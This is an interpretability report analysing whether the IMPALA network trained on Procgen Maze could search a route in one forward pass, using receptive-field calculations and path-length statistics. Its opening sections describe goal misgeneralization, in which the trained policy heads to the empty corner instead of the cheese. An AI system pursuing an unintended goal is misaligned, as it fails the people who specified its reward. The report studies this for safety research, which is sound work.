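# Can the IMPALA network search a Procgen maze in one forward pass? Receptive field and path length

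## The network, the mazes and the question

IMPALA is a convolutional neural network, a kind of network built to process pictures, and researchers often use it to train computer players for simple video games. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *IMPALA*, along with a training system of the same name. One of the games it plays is Procgen Maze, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Maze is one of sixteen games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built to test how well trained players handle levels they have not seen before. The network takes in one picture of the maze and outputs one move, a calculation called a forward pass. It then receives a new picture and starts the calculation again from nothing.

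In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained IMPALA networks on mazes with the cheese in or near the top-right corner, then put the cheese elsewhere. One of those networks takes the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the empty corner in others. What calculation produces those moves? The network might represent a target square and search for a route to it. Or it might follow cues that usually work, such as heading up and right wherever the floor is open and turning towards cheese when it is close.

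Each step of a search needs the result of the one before, so a network with fifteen convolutional layers can do only a limited number of steps in one forward pass.

### Training with the cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained the network with reinforcement learning, in which it plays a game repeatedly and its weights are adjusted to favour the actions that earned reward. The only reward was for reaching the cheese, which also ended the game. In ordinary Maze the cheese is placed at random. Following an idea of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, they fixed it in the top-right corner, and in further runs let it vary within a region around that corner.

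Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analysed the resulting networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They describe fifteen networks. For network number *n*, the cheese lay on a random open square among the top-right *n*×*n* squares, and most of their work concerns the network with *n* = 5. Each network trained for 200 million moves on 100,000 different mazes. Its skill is unlikely to come from memorised routes, since Cobbe and colleagues found that players need as many as 10,000 levels, a tenth of that number, before they score as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

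Langosco and colleagues call the outcome goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the player stays capable but pursues something other than what its reward specified. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a route τ. One is a mixture of goal-seeking agents, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$, where each *R* is a possible goal and η its prior probability. The other is a similar mixture of "devices", policies with no goal. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward while its routes are, on average, more probable under the agents than under the devices. In their worked example, a device reacts only to a local cue, the contents of the square straight ahead of it. They applied the test to shortest routes to the wrong target, generated by a hand-written rule on a 20×20 grid, and it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent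 had produced them.

The test can't show what happens inside the network, because a network that searches for the corner would take the same routes and get the same score as one with very good cues for reaching it. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not address mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself runs an optimization process, such as a search over routes. They also point out that a network can pursue the wrong goal without any such process.

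### The mazes

Cobbe and colleagues generate the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm. Each maze is a grid of squares, and each square is either wall or open floor. The algorithm starts with separate patches of floor that have walls between them. It goes through the walls in random order and removes one only if the patches on its two sides are not yet connected, so no removal can close a loop. The result is a tree maze, in which exactly one route joins any two open squares without doubling back. Path length is the number of one-square moves on the shortest open route between two squares, which in a tree maze is that single route.

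Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the generator samples the size uniformly over that range, according to the software's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*. The game grid is always 25×25, with solid wall filling the space around a smaller maze. The network receives the whole grid as a colour picture of 64×64 pixels, so a square is about 2.56 pixels wide whatever the size of the maze (own arithmetic), and most boundaries between squares fall inside pixels.

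The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right. All Procgen games share a list of fifteen actions, and eleven of them do nothing in Maze, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses a variant with a yellow line in place of the cheese and a limit of 500 moves. Reaching the goal within such a limit is weak evidence of planning. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with the picture blanked out to see what it could score without visual information. It averaged 4 points out of 10 on the hard setting of Maze, which Langosco and colleagues also used. Since each maze gives either 10 points or none, the policy found the cheese in roughly four mazes out of ten.

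The network has no memory between moves. The original IMPALA design included a recurrent part, which carries information from one picture to the next, but Langosco and colleagues left it out and gave the network only one picture at a time. Cobbe and colleagues had found that players without memory do about as well on the standard games. (They also supply a separate version of Maze that does require memory, with larger mazes and only a small patch around the mouse visible.) The lack of memory simplifies the question of search, because the network cannot do part of a search before one move and the rest before the next. Only the mouse's new position in the next picture carries over.

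Later researchers have changed the mazes as well as the cheese, which matters when comparing results. The version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) keeps the cheese-in-the-corner idea but has a fixed size and randomly placed wall blocks, which can leave several routes between two squares. The final mazes in the yellow-line study were 5×5 with no dead ends. Neither kind of maze is a tree in general.

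### Breadth-first search on a small maze

Breadth-first search is the standard way to find a shortest route on a grid. It marks the starting square, then in each round marks every unmarked open square one move from those marked in the previous round, until it reaches the target. The squares marked in the latest round form the wavefront.

Here is a 5×5 tree maze, with `#` for wall, `M` for the mouse and `C` for the cheese. The number in each open square on the right is the round in which a search from the mouse marks it.

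```
maze              round in which the search marks the square

. . . . .          8   7   6   7   8
# # . # #          #   #   5   #   #
. . . # C          2   3   4   #  10
. # . # .          1   #   5   #   9
M # . . .          0   #   6   7   8
```

The wavefront contains one square for the first four rounds. At the central square the maze forks and the wavefront splits. One part goes up into two dead ends, and the other goes down and around, reaching the cheese in round 10. The path length from mouse to cheese is therefore 10. The rounds cannot run in parallel because each one depends on the result of the one before.

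Running the same search backwards from the cheese makes it easier to choose a move. This labels every open square with its path length to the cheese, and the mouse should step to the neighbour with the smallest number. At the central square, the neighbour above is labelled 7 and the neighbour below is labelled 5, so the mouse should move down.

That fork also shows why cues can fail. The cheese is two squares to its right, behind a wall, so "go towards the cheese" doesn't work. Suppose we wall up the square just below the cheese and open the square just above it. The maze is still a tree, but the correct move at the fork is now up, even though neither changed square touches the fork. Choosing the correct move therefore requires taking account of walls farther away and how they connect, which is harder than detecting them.

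### The network, layer by layer

A layer of the network outputs a stack of maps, which are grids of numbers laid out like the picture. Each map is a channel. The picture has three channels, for red, green and blue. A unit is one position in a layer's output together with its values in all the channels.

A 3×3 convolution computes each new unit from the unit at the same position and its eight neighbours. If $x_k$ is input channel $k$, then output channel $c$ at position $(i, j)$ is

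$$y_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{p=-1}^{1} \sum_{q=-1}^{1} w_{c,k}(p,q)\, x_k(i+p,\, j+q).$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constants $b$, and the convolution uses the same ones at every position. A convolution that detects "open floor with a mark next to it" therefore does so everywhere on the map at once, as a round of breadth-first search requires.

Max-pooling takes the largest value in each 3×3 window of each channel. The windows are two units apart, so the height and width of the maps halve. Each pooling layer also doubles the stride, which is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring units.

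A residual block takes an input $x$ and returns $x + F(x)$, where $F$ is a pair of convolutions, each preceded by a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the output includes $x$ itself, the block can keep what earlier layers computed, such as marks from earlier rounds of a search, and add to it.

The network strings these together in three blocks of the same design, and finishes with a layer that connects everything to everything:

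| Part | Operation | Map size after it | Stride | Channels, standard | Channels, cheese network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | colour picture | 64×64 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Block 1 | 3×3 convolution | 64×64 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| | 3×3 max-pool | 32×32 | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| | two residual blocks | 32×32 | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| Block 2 | 3×3 convolution | 32×32 | 2 | 32 | 128 |
| | 3×3 max-pool | 16×16 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
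| | two residual blocks | 16×16 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| Block 3 | 3×3 convolution | 16×16 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| | 3×3 max-pool | 8×8 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| | two residual blocks | 8×8 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| End | flatten to one list | 2,048 or 8,192 numbers | | | |
| | fully connected layer | 256 numbers | | | |
| | move output | 15 scores, one per action | | | |

Besides the move output, the network has a second output, an estimate of future reward, which is used only in training. Each of the three blocks has one convolution of its own and four inside its residual blocks, which makes fifteen in total. Within a block, a nonlinear operation, either pooling or a rectifier, always separates one convolution from the next. The two borders between blocks have no such operation, because a block ends by adding the output of its last convolution to the input of its last residual block, and the next block starts with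 a convolution. The two convolutions at each border therefore act as one larger convolution. If a serial step is one convolution, or one such merged pair, followed by a nonlinear operation, the fifteen convolutions make thirteen serial steps before the fully connected layer.

The widths in the standard column come from *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025), which gives 626,256 weights for the whole network. Nearly 84% of those belong to the fully connected layer, so the convolutional layers are quite small. The cheese network is a wider copy. Mini and colleagues report 3.5 million weights, fifteen convolutional layers, and 128 channels on the 16×16 maps of block 2. That is four times the standard 32, and four is one of the factors by which Cobbe and colleagues had widened every layer in their own tests. The 64 and 128 channels for blocks 1 and 3 assume the same factor throughout.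 Counting weights from the table (own arithmetic) gives exactly 626,256 for the standard network and about 3.65 million for the wide one, close enough to the reported figure that no other whole-number factor would fit.

Widening the network is a limited remedy here. Cobbe and colleagues found that wider versions learn faster and do better on new levels, but every version has the same thirteen serial steps and fifteen convolutions. One convolution works on the 64×64 map, five on the 32×32 maps, five on the 16×16 maps and four on the 8×8 maps. Units are 4 pixels apart on the 16×16 maps and 8 pixels apart on the 8×8 maps, while a maze square is only 2.56 pixels wide, so a single unit on these maps has to describe more than one square. More channels give it room to do that, but they don't add serial steps.

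### What would a search need?

Whether the network could find a route to a target before it outputs a move comes down to three separate questions.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the picture that can influence it, and its reach is half the width of that region. If the cheese lies outside a unit's receptive field, it cannot influence that unit, regardless of training. The fully connected layer at the end draws on the whole picture, so the cheese can always affect the move. But that layer comes after all the convolutions, so the network has little computation left to work out a route.

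Completing a search that advances one square at a time is a stricter requirement than passing information about the cheese to the fork. In the small maze above, the cheese is two squares from the fork in a straight line but six moves away through the maze. A couple of convolutions could pass along the cheese's location, but a step-by-step search would still need six rounds to connect it to the fork. Each method of tracing routes has a path-length budget, the longest path it can trace within one forward pass. For a search that advances one square per serial step, the budget cannot exceed thirteen moves, and routes in a 25×25 maze can be far longer.

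Breadth-first search is only one way to find a route, and a network might use a faster one. It could work out short stretches of route all over the maze at the same time and then join them, up to doubling their length each round. It could also exploit the fact that the maze is a tree. Showing that the network can't search one square at a time would not rule out these methods. However, even if a method fits into fifteen layers in theory, training may never produce it.

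## How far information travels through the layers

A unit's receptive field depends only on the window sizes and strides of the layers beneath it, so we can calculate it without running the network. Each 3×3 convolution brings a unit information from units one step away on the map below. One step is one pixel on the first map and eight pixels on the last, so fifteen convolutions carry information much farther than fifteen pixels.

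### Working out the receptive field

Suppose the units of a map are $s$ pixels apart, and each has a receptive field $r$ pixels wide. A layer with a window $k$ units wide combines $k$ neighbours. The two outermost are $(k-1)s$ pixels apart, so the new unit's field is wider than theirs by that amount:

$$r \leftarrow r + (k-1)\,s$$

The calculation starts with a receptive field of $r = 1$, since a pixel depends only on itself, and a stride of $s = 1$. Each pooling layer doubles the stride, $s \leftarrow 2s$.

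Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn the recursion into a single sum over the layers,

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the window width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the number of units by which layer $i$ moves its window. They also cover networks in which a signal can take several routes. In a residual block it can skip both convolutions or pass through them, and the longest route sets the width of the field, so both convolutions count. A rectifier works on one unit at a time and adds nothing.

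The table shows the results of the recursion for the whole network. Reach is $(r-1)/2$, which excludes the pixel at the centre of the field. The last column is the reach divided by 2.56, the width in pixels of one square on the 25×25 grid.

| Part | Layer | Stride going in | Width added | Receptive field (pixels) | Reach (pixels) | Reach (squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | convolution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
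| | max-pool | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| | first residual block | 2 | 4 + 4 | 13 | 6 | 2.3 |
| | second residual block | 2 | 4 + 4 | 21 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Block 2 | convolution | 2 | 4 | 25 | 12 | 4.7 |
| | max-pool | 2 | 4 | 29 | 14 | 5.5 |
| | first residual block | 4 | 8 + 8 | 45 | 22 | 8.6 |
| | second residual block | 4 | 8 + 8 | 61 | 30 | 11.7 |
| Block 3 | convolution | 4 | 8 | 69 | 34 | 13.3 |
| | max-pool | 4 | 8 | 77 | 38 | 14.8 |
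| | first residual block | 8 | 16 + 16 | 109 | 54 | 21.1 |
| | second residual block | 8 | 16 + 16 | 141 | 70 | 27.3 |

The rows are this report's own calculations, but *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a study of larger input pictures in reinforcement learning, also gives a total of 141 pixels for the standard network. It reports that adding a fourth block raises the field to 301 pixels, and that using windows five units wide raises it to 281. The recursion reproduces both figures, though it gives 281 only if the pooling windows widen along with the convolutions. The field doesn't depend on the number of channels, so the wide cheese network also has a field of 141 pixels.

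If the stride stayed at 1 throughout, fifteen 3×3 convolutions would reach fifteen pixels in each direction, or less than six squares of the maze. The pooling layers extend this reach, mainly by doubling the stride. Their windows also add a little, and leaving them out of the calculation gives a field of 127 pixels and a reach of 63, both slightly too small.

Block 1 adds 10 pixels of reach, block 2 adds 20 and block 3 adds 40, for a total of 70. The last four convolutions, which run on 8×8 maps, add 32 of those pixels. Most of the reach therefore comes late in the network, on maps with very few units.

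### Does every unit cover the whole picture?

The network receives the whole maze, but a single unit may not be able to depend on all of it.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* puts the width of the field at about 220% of the picture's width at 64 pixels and about 125% at 112 pixels, which it takes as full coverage. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on reconstructing medical images, similarly holds that information can pass between all pixels once the field is wider than the 640-pixel image. This rule works for a unit in the middle of the picture, but a unit in the corner needs a field nearly twice as wide as the picture, because half of the field's width extends past the edge. On a 112-pixel picture, the corner unit of this network gets information from only the first 71 pixels along each side.

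Araujo, Norris and Sim give a formula for exactly which input pixels each unit covers. It accounts for padding, the empty border that a layer adds around a map so that windows fit at the edges. If the pixels along one side of a 64-pixel image are numbered from 0 to 63, and the units of the last map from 0 to 7, then unit $u$ covers the pixels from $8u - P$ to $8u - P + 140$. Here $P$ is the sum over all layers of each layer's left padding multiplied by the combined stride of the layers before it.

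$P$ depends on how the software pads. Two PyTorch versions of the network, OpenAI's *ppo_ewma/impala_cnn.py* and the one in the duo_ai package, add one unit on each side of every convolution and every pool, which makes $P = 70$. TensorFlow's "same" setting pads the convolutions in the same way, but on maps of these sizes it pads the pools only on the right and bottom, which makes $P = 63$ (own arithmetic).

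| Padding at the pools | Pixels covered by unit 0 | Pixels covered by unit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| both sides | −70 to 70 | −14 to 126 |
| right and bottom only | −63 to 77 | −7 to 133 |

Pixel positions below 0 or above 63 are in the padding. Every range includes positions 0 to 63, and the units between the two ends have intermediate ranges, so all 64 units of the last map cover the whole picture under both conventions.

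Every unit's receptive field covers the whole picture only after the last convolution. One convolution earlier, the field is 125 pixels wide, and a unit at the edge misses the last column of pixels on the far side. At the end of block 2, the field is 61 pixels wide, so no unit covers the full width of the 64-pixel picture.

### From pixels to squares

On a grid $n$ squares across, each square is $64/n$ pixels wide, so a reach of 70 pixels covers $70n/64$, or about $1.09n$, squares. The two most distant squares in a row are $n-1$ apart, so the reach is slightly more than enough to connect them for any $n$.

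In the hard setting, which is 25 squares across, the reach is about 27 squares. The easy setting uses a smaller grid. If that grid is 15 squares across, each square is about 4.27 pixels wide and the reach is about 16 squares, while the most distant squares in a row are 14 apart.

These are straight-line distances. Because the windows are square, a reach of 27 squares extends 27 to the side and 27 up at the same time, so even opposite corners of the maze are within reach of each other. A mouse walking between those corners would need at least 48 moves. Mistaking 70 pixels for 70 squares makes the network look able to follow very long corridors, and mistaking fifteen convolutions for a reach of fifteen squares makes it look unable to connect the two sides of the maze.

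The network loses spatial detail as information travels farther, because each unit on the 16×16 and 8×8 maps represents more than one maze square. On the 25×25 grid, information travels only 12 pixels, less than five squares, before the second pooling layer. It travels the rest of the distance on those coarser maps, and each unit on the last map represents a patch of about ten squares.

In the easy setting, squares are 4.27 pixels wide, so a stride of 4 still gives about one unit per square. The stride stays at 4 until the third pooling layer, by which point information has travelled 34 pixels, or eight squares. An IMPALA network trained on easy mazes therefore has more convolutions that can treat squares separately, and the mazes are also smaller.

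### Halfway through the network

In the output of the first residual block in block 2, Mini and colleagues found channels that follow the position of the cheese. This output is a set of 16×16 maps with units 4 pixels apart. Each unit's receptive field is 45 pixels wide, so it reaches 22 pixels, or 8.6 squares, in each direction. A unit at this depth can combine the cheese with walls up to about eight squares away, but it can't depend on anything farther.

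The later layers add the remaining 96 pixels of width, which is 48 pixels, or nearly 19 squares, of reach in each direction. The second residual block of block 2 adds 8 of those 48 pixels, and block 3 adds the other 40. This matters for experiments in which researchers change a value in this layer and watch what the mouse does, because the change can spread only through the later layers.

With padding on both sides of the pools, a change in any of this layer's columns 2 to 12 (counting from 0 to 15) can affect every unit of the last map. A change in the three rightmost columns cannot affect the leftmost column of the last map (own arithmetic). In a full-size maze, those three columns correspond roughly to the five rightmost columns of squares, and the mouse starts at the far left. So a false cheese signal placed in the top-right corner of this layer can't influence the unit nearest the mouse's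 starting square. It can affect the first move only through other units, which also feed into the fully connected layer. Real cheese in that corner is less restricted because its influence has already spread up to 22 pixels by this layer.

### Influence fades towards the edge

The receptive field shows which pixels can influence a unit, but not how much. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the effective receptive field in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It is the part of the receptive field that has a non-negligible effect on the unit, and they showed that it takes up only a fraction of the whole.

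A pixel at the centre of the field can influence the unit by many routes through the layers, for example one step left in one layer and one step right in a later one. A pixel at the very corner has a single route, which moves outwards in the same direction at every layer. Luo and colleagues work this out first for the simplest network, a stack of convolutions with equal weights and no nonlinear operations. Along one axis, each 3×3 layer shares a pixel's influence equally between three positions, just as a random walker might step left, stay put or step right. After many layers the influence follows a bell curve. For $n$ layers with windows $k$ wide and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is

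$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With $k = 3$ that is $\sqrt{2n/3}$, while the reach grows as $n$. Adding layers therefore makes the effective field wider in pixels but smaller as a share of the full one. In their experiments on artificial networks, the effective field grew roughly as $n^{0.56}$ and its share shrank roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, close to the predicted exponents of $0.5$ and $-0.5$. IMPALA has both pooling-like steps, which they found widen the effective field, and skip connections, which they found shrink it. A skip connection passes a residual block's input on unchanged.

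The same reasoning gives a rough figure for this network (own arithmetic). With a stride of $s$ pixels each layer adds $\tfrac{2}{3}s^2$ to the variance. Summing over the fifteen convolutions and three pools, and treating a pool as if it spread influence evenly over its window, gives

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}(18 + 72 + 288) = 252, \qquad \sigma \approx 15.9 \text{ pixels},$$

where the three numbers in the bracket come from the three blocks. This is about six squares, against a reach of 27. If the skip connection in each residual block carries as much as the convolutions do, the figure drops to about 12 pixels. On either estimate, a pixel 24 squares away along a row has less than a thousandth of the influence of one at the centre.

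The first estimate gives standard deviations of 3.5, 7.7 and 15.9 pixels at the ends of the three blocks, so the effective field roughly doubles from block to block. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the same pattern in ResNet-50, a much deeper residual network for recognising photographs, whose effective field grew by a factor close to 2 per stage, matching the stride.

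However, training tends to widen the effective field, so an untrained network with even weights is a poor stand-in for a trained one. Luo and colleagues followed two residual networks through training. The first classified photographs 32 pixels wide and had a theoretical field of 74 pixels. Its effective field grew considerably but still didn't fill the picture. The second labelled the parts of street scenes and had a theoretical field of 505 pixels. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across at the start of training to almost 150 at the end.

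A distant pixel's influence does not have to be small. Luo and colleagues found that the equal-weight bell curve is widest when each convolution puts all its weight on the four corners of its window. A trained network can carry information further, since a convolution with one large weight at the edge of its window shifts a signal by one unit. Several of these in a row would carry a signal from the cheese a long way without weakening it. Long-range information helps in solving mazes, so training may favor such weights, but this would have to be measured.

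Work in other fields supports this. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026), which studies networks that predict a function from a few of its values, found effective fields that adapt to the task in models able to use the entire input. A network may also lose some accuracy at long range even when its theoretical field covers the whole input. *Efficient identification of critical regions via Flow Matching-based Monte Carlo initialization* (2025) describes a network for simulating physical systems on a lattice. Its theoretical reach of 19 sites covered the lattice, but its output still deviated slightly from the correct long-range correlations at distances of about 16 sites. The paper attributes this to weak influence near the edge of the field.

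### Measuring the effective receptive field

The standard method uses gradients, which measure how much an output changes for a tiny change in an input. The software that trains a network can already compute them. Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at a central unit of the top map and 0 at every other unit, then passed it backwards through the network to the picture. The result shows how strongly each pixel affects the chosen unit. It varies from picture to picture, so a stable answer requires averaging over many pictures. For the maze network, that would mean averaging the absolute values of the gradients over thousands of mazes, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

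The size of an effective receptive field depends heavily on the cut-off, which is a matter of choice. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* takes one standard deviation as the radius. Luo and colleagues count pixels above about 4.6% of the central value in their experiments. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which measured a trained network that simulates how materials change over time, counts pixels above 1% of the maximum. For the same bell curve with $\sigma = 15.9$ pixels, these rules give radii of about 16, 39 and 48 pixels, or 6, 15 and 19 squares (own arithmetic).

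The term "effective receptive field" can also be confusing. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for every pixel that could influence a unit, which is the full receptive field calculated above. A reader who mistakes such a calculated figure for a measurement will greatly overestimate how far the network's influence extends.

Gradients can be misleading for mazes because they measure the network's response to tiny changes in colour. Turning a wall into floor is a large change, and the network may respond to it quite differently. A rectifier that outputs zero also blocks the gradient, even when a larger change would switch it on.

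Changing distant parts of the maze and running the network again avoids both problems. The simplest change is to move the cheese. Moving a wall takes more care because the maze must remain a tree. Opening one wall means closing another square, as in the earlier 5×5 example.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a write-up of a project on the cheese network, used a test of this kind. It compared activations throughout the network on two mazes that differed only in the position of a single wall, chosen so that the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other. It weighed each difference against how much that activation varies across random mazes. One channel in the last convolutional layer stood out. Its total over the 8×8 map was about 35 to 37 in the versions where the route to the cheese went up, and between 1 and 11 in the others, which included rotated copies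 of both mazes. A single wall can therefore change the last map substantially. Repeating the test with walls progressively farther from the mouse would measure the effective receptive field in squares, for wall changes that alter the route.

### The fully connected layer

After the last convolution the network flattens its 8×8 maps into one list of numbers and passes the list through a rectifier to the fully connected layer. If $f_c(i,j)$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, each of the 256 outputs is

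$$z_m = \max\Big(0,\; b_m + \sum_{c,i,j} W_m(c,i,j)\,\max\big(0, f_c(i,j)\big)\Big).$$

The move scores are weighted sums of these 256 numbers. Because the fully connected layer sums over every position in the last map, the whole picture could affect every move even if each unit of that map covered only a few squares. Distant cheese can therefore influence the mouse even when the effective field measured before this layer is small, since one unit near the cheese and another near the mouse can both feed the same output.

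The layer takes input from the whole picture, but it computes only one weighted sum and applies one rectifier. It can detect combinations such as "mouse at the lower left and cheese at the upper right". Following a corridor through several turns would need many steps in sequence. The layer also has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so what it learns about one part of the maze doesn't carry over to other parts the way it would in a convolution.

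Trumpp and colleagues replaced the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its average, so the next layer receives each channel's overall strength but no direct information about position. They also moved the characters in images from another Procgen game, Bigfish, while keeping the background still. This changed the standard network's action probabilities a great deal and the average-pooling network's much less. Across all sixteen games, their largest average-pooling network scored on average 17% higher on new levels than the standard design, with 35% fewer weights. Weights tied to particular positions therefore do not seem essential for Procgen as a whole.

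A network with averaging could still solve mazes if its convolutions brought the necessary information to the mouse's position. The units around the mouse would then hold the choice of move, and the last layer would only have to read it off. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found signs of this in the cheese network, even though that network flattens its maps instead of averaging them. In the channel that responded to the moved wall, high values appeared only around the mouse's position. If the network chooses its move there, the convolutions must carry information about distant walls and cheese to that position, and the effective receptive field limits how much of it arrives.

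## How long the paths in Procgen mazes are

The mouse has to go around walls, so its routes can be much longer than the 27 squares that information can travel in a straight line. The shape of the grid limits how long they can be. Physicists have studied the kind of random tree that these mazes form.

### Limits set by the grid

The generator starts with a regular grid of open squares, the rooms, with one square of wall between each pair of neighbours. When it removes a wall, that square becomes open floor and links the two rooms. A row of $k$ rooms has $k-1$ squares between them, so a maze with $k$ rooms on each side is $n = 2k-1$ squares wide, which is always odd. *Procgen Benchmark* describes uniform sampling of maze sizes. The averages over sizes in this section assume that this sampling covers only the twelve sizes the construction allows, from 3×3 to 25×25, so that each makes up a twelfth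 of the levels.

The mouse starts in the bottom-left room. To reach the opposite corner it has to go $n-1$ squares right and $n-1$ squares up, so the route takes at least $2(n-1)$ moves, or 48 in the largest maze. The cheese network was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. The nearest of these is four squares closer in each direction, so reaching it takes at least $2(n-5)$ moves, or 40 in the largest maze.

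If the cheese is on a random open square, the minimum averages about $n-1$ moves, or 24 in the largest maze. The generator is equally likely to produce a maze and the same maze rotated by half a turn, so the average position of an open square is the middle of the grid, which is $(n-1)/2$ squares to the right of the start and $(n-1)/2$ squares above it.

In a maze with $k^2$ rooms, the shortest route is at most $2(k^2-1)$ moves long. A tree that joins $k^2$ rooms has $k^2-1$ links, each link takes two moves, and a shortest route never uses a link twice. For the largest maze, which has 13×13 rooms, the limit is 336 moves. A maze can reach this limit with a single corridor that runs back and forth along the rows, visits every room and ends in the top-right corner.

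The table gives the limits I calculated, in moves, for every maze size. At the two smallest sizes, the 5×5 region covers the whole maze, so the region sets no minimum.

| Maze size | Rooms | Open squares | To the opposite corner, at least | To the top-right 5×5 region, at least | To random cheese, average at least | Any route, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 2×2 | 7 | 4 | – | 2 | 6 |
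| 5×5 | 3×3 | 17 | 8 | – | 4 | 16 |
| 7×7 | 4×4 | 31 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| 9×9 | 5×5 | 49 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| 11×11 | 6×6 | 71 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 70 |
| 13×13 | 7×7 | 97 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 96 |
| 15×15 | 8×8 | 127 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 126 |
| 17×17 | 9×9 | 161 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 160 |
| 19×19 | 10×10 | 199 | 36 | 28 | 18 | 198 |
| 21×21 | 11×11 | 241 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 240 |
| 23×23 | 12×12 | 287 | 44 | 36 | 22 | 286 |
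| 25×25 | 13×13 | 337 | 48 | 40 | 24 | 336 |

The opposite corner is at least 16 moves from the start at nine of the twelve maze sizes, more than the network's thirteen serial steps. If the cheese is anywhere in the top-right 5×5 region, the route takes at least 16 moves at the seven sizes from 13×13 up. The upper limit on route length guarantees only for 3×3 mazes that every route fits within thirteen moves.

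Even the longest routes fit within the 500-move limit, since a mouse that makes no mistakes needs 336 moves to complete them.

### Where routes fall between the limits

In a 3×3 maze the four rooms form a ring, and the generator leaves one of the four walls between them standing. One way round the ring is always open, so the route to the opposite corner always takes 4 moves.

A 5×5 maze has nine rooms, and there are 192 ways to join them into a tree. I counted the ways to attach the remaining rooms to each possible route between opposite corners without closing a loop. The route has the minimum of 8 moves in 170 of the mazes, 12 moves in 20, and 16 moves in 2 (own arithmetic). Kruskal's algorithm does not make all 192 mazes equally likely, so these counts do not give the probability of each length. The algorithm leaves a wall standing only if every wall on some other route between the two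 rooms it separates came earlier in the random order. This is more likely when the other route has three links than when it has five.

At 5×5, the minimum is a good guide to the typical route length. It becomes a worse guide as the grid grows, because Kruskal's algorithm ignores length when it chooses between routes. Of all the routes that would connect two rooms if every wall were gone, it keeps the one whose last wall comes earliest in the random order. For example, it keeps a detour of twenty links instead of a direct link if all twenty of the detour's walls come before the direct link's wall.

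The result is called a minimum spanning tree. If each wall has a random weight, the minimum spanning tree is the set of removed walls that joins all the rooms with the lowest total weight. Dobrin and Duxbury point out in *Minimum spanning trees on random networks* that the tree depends only on the order of the weights. Removing walls in random order therefore produces the same distribution of trees as drawing random weights from any continuous distribution, so results about one method apply to the other.

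Dobrin and Duxbury built such trees on square grids of 401×401 points and averaged over 2,000 of them. The number of links $m$ on the route between two points grew with the straight-line distance $d$ as

$$m \approx A\, d^{\,1.22},$$

with an uncertainty of 0.01 in the exponent. Here $A$ is a constant, and $d$ counts the spacing between neighbouring points as 1. Sweeney and Middleton (2013), in *Minimal spanning trees at the percolation threshold*, found 1.216 with an uncertainty of 0.001, using grids of up to 2048×2048 points. They also tested their method on a kind of tree whose exponent is known to be exactly 5/4. One of the two ran the analysis without knowing where the data came from, and got 1.2499.

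An exponent above 1 means that routes become more roundabout without limit as distance grows. *Scaling Limits for Minimal and Random Spanning Trees in Two Dimensions* proves the related result that, as the grid becomes infinitely fine, the branches of these trees almost surely have a dimension greater than one, so they are rougher than any smooth curve.

### Applying the exponent to a small maze

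Counted in rooms, opposite corners are twice as far apart in a 25×25 maze as in a 13×13 maze. The exponent implies that the route between them is about $2^{1.22} \approx 2.3$ times as long, compared with 2 times for a straight line. The exponent therefore makes only a modest difference over Procgen's range of sizes, and the constant $A$ matters at least as much. Neither measurement of the exponent gives a value of $A$ for grids this small.

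Procgen's grid is also far too small for the exponent to hold accurately. Sweeney and Middleton left out all routes shorter than 425 links in two dimensions, because the regular spacing of the grid distorted the results below that length. The longest possible route in a full-size Procgen maze has 168 links, so they would have left out every Procgen route. Their trees also grew on grids whose opposite edges join up, whereas a Procgen maze has hard edges and the mouse starts in a corner, where the route can leave in only two directions. Finally, their trees covered only a cluster of points. Sweeney and Middleton note that it's unclear whether this affects the exponent, but Dobrin and Duxbury's trees, which cover the whole grid, give the same value within the error.

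$A$ is probably above 1. The largest maze has 312 pairs of neighbouring rooms. The tree links 168 of them directly, and a wall separates the other 144. Going around a wall takes at least three links, so the average route between neighbouring rooms is at least $(168 + 3 \times 144)/312 \approx 1.9$ links, compared with one link in a straight line.

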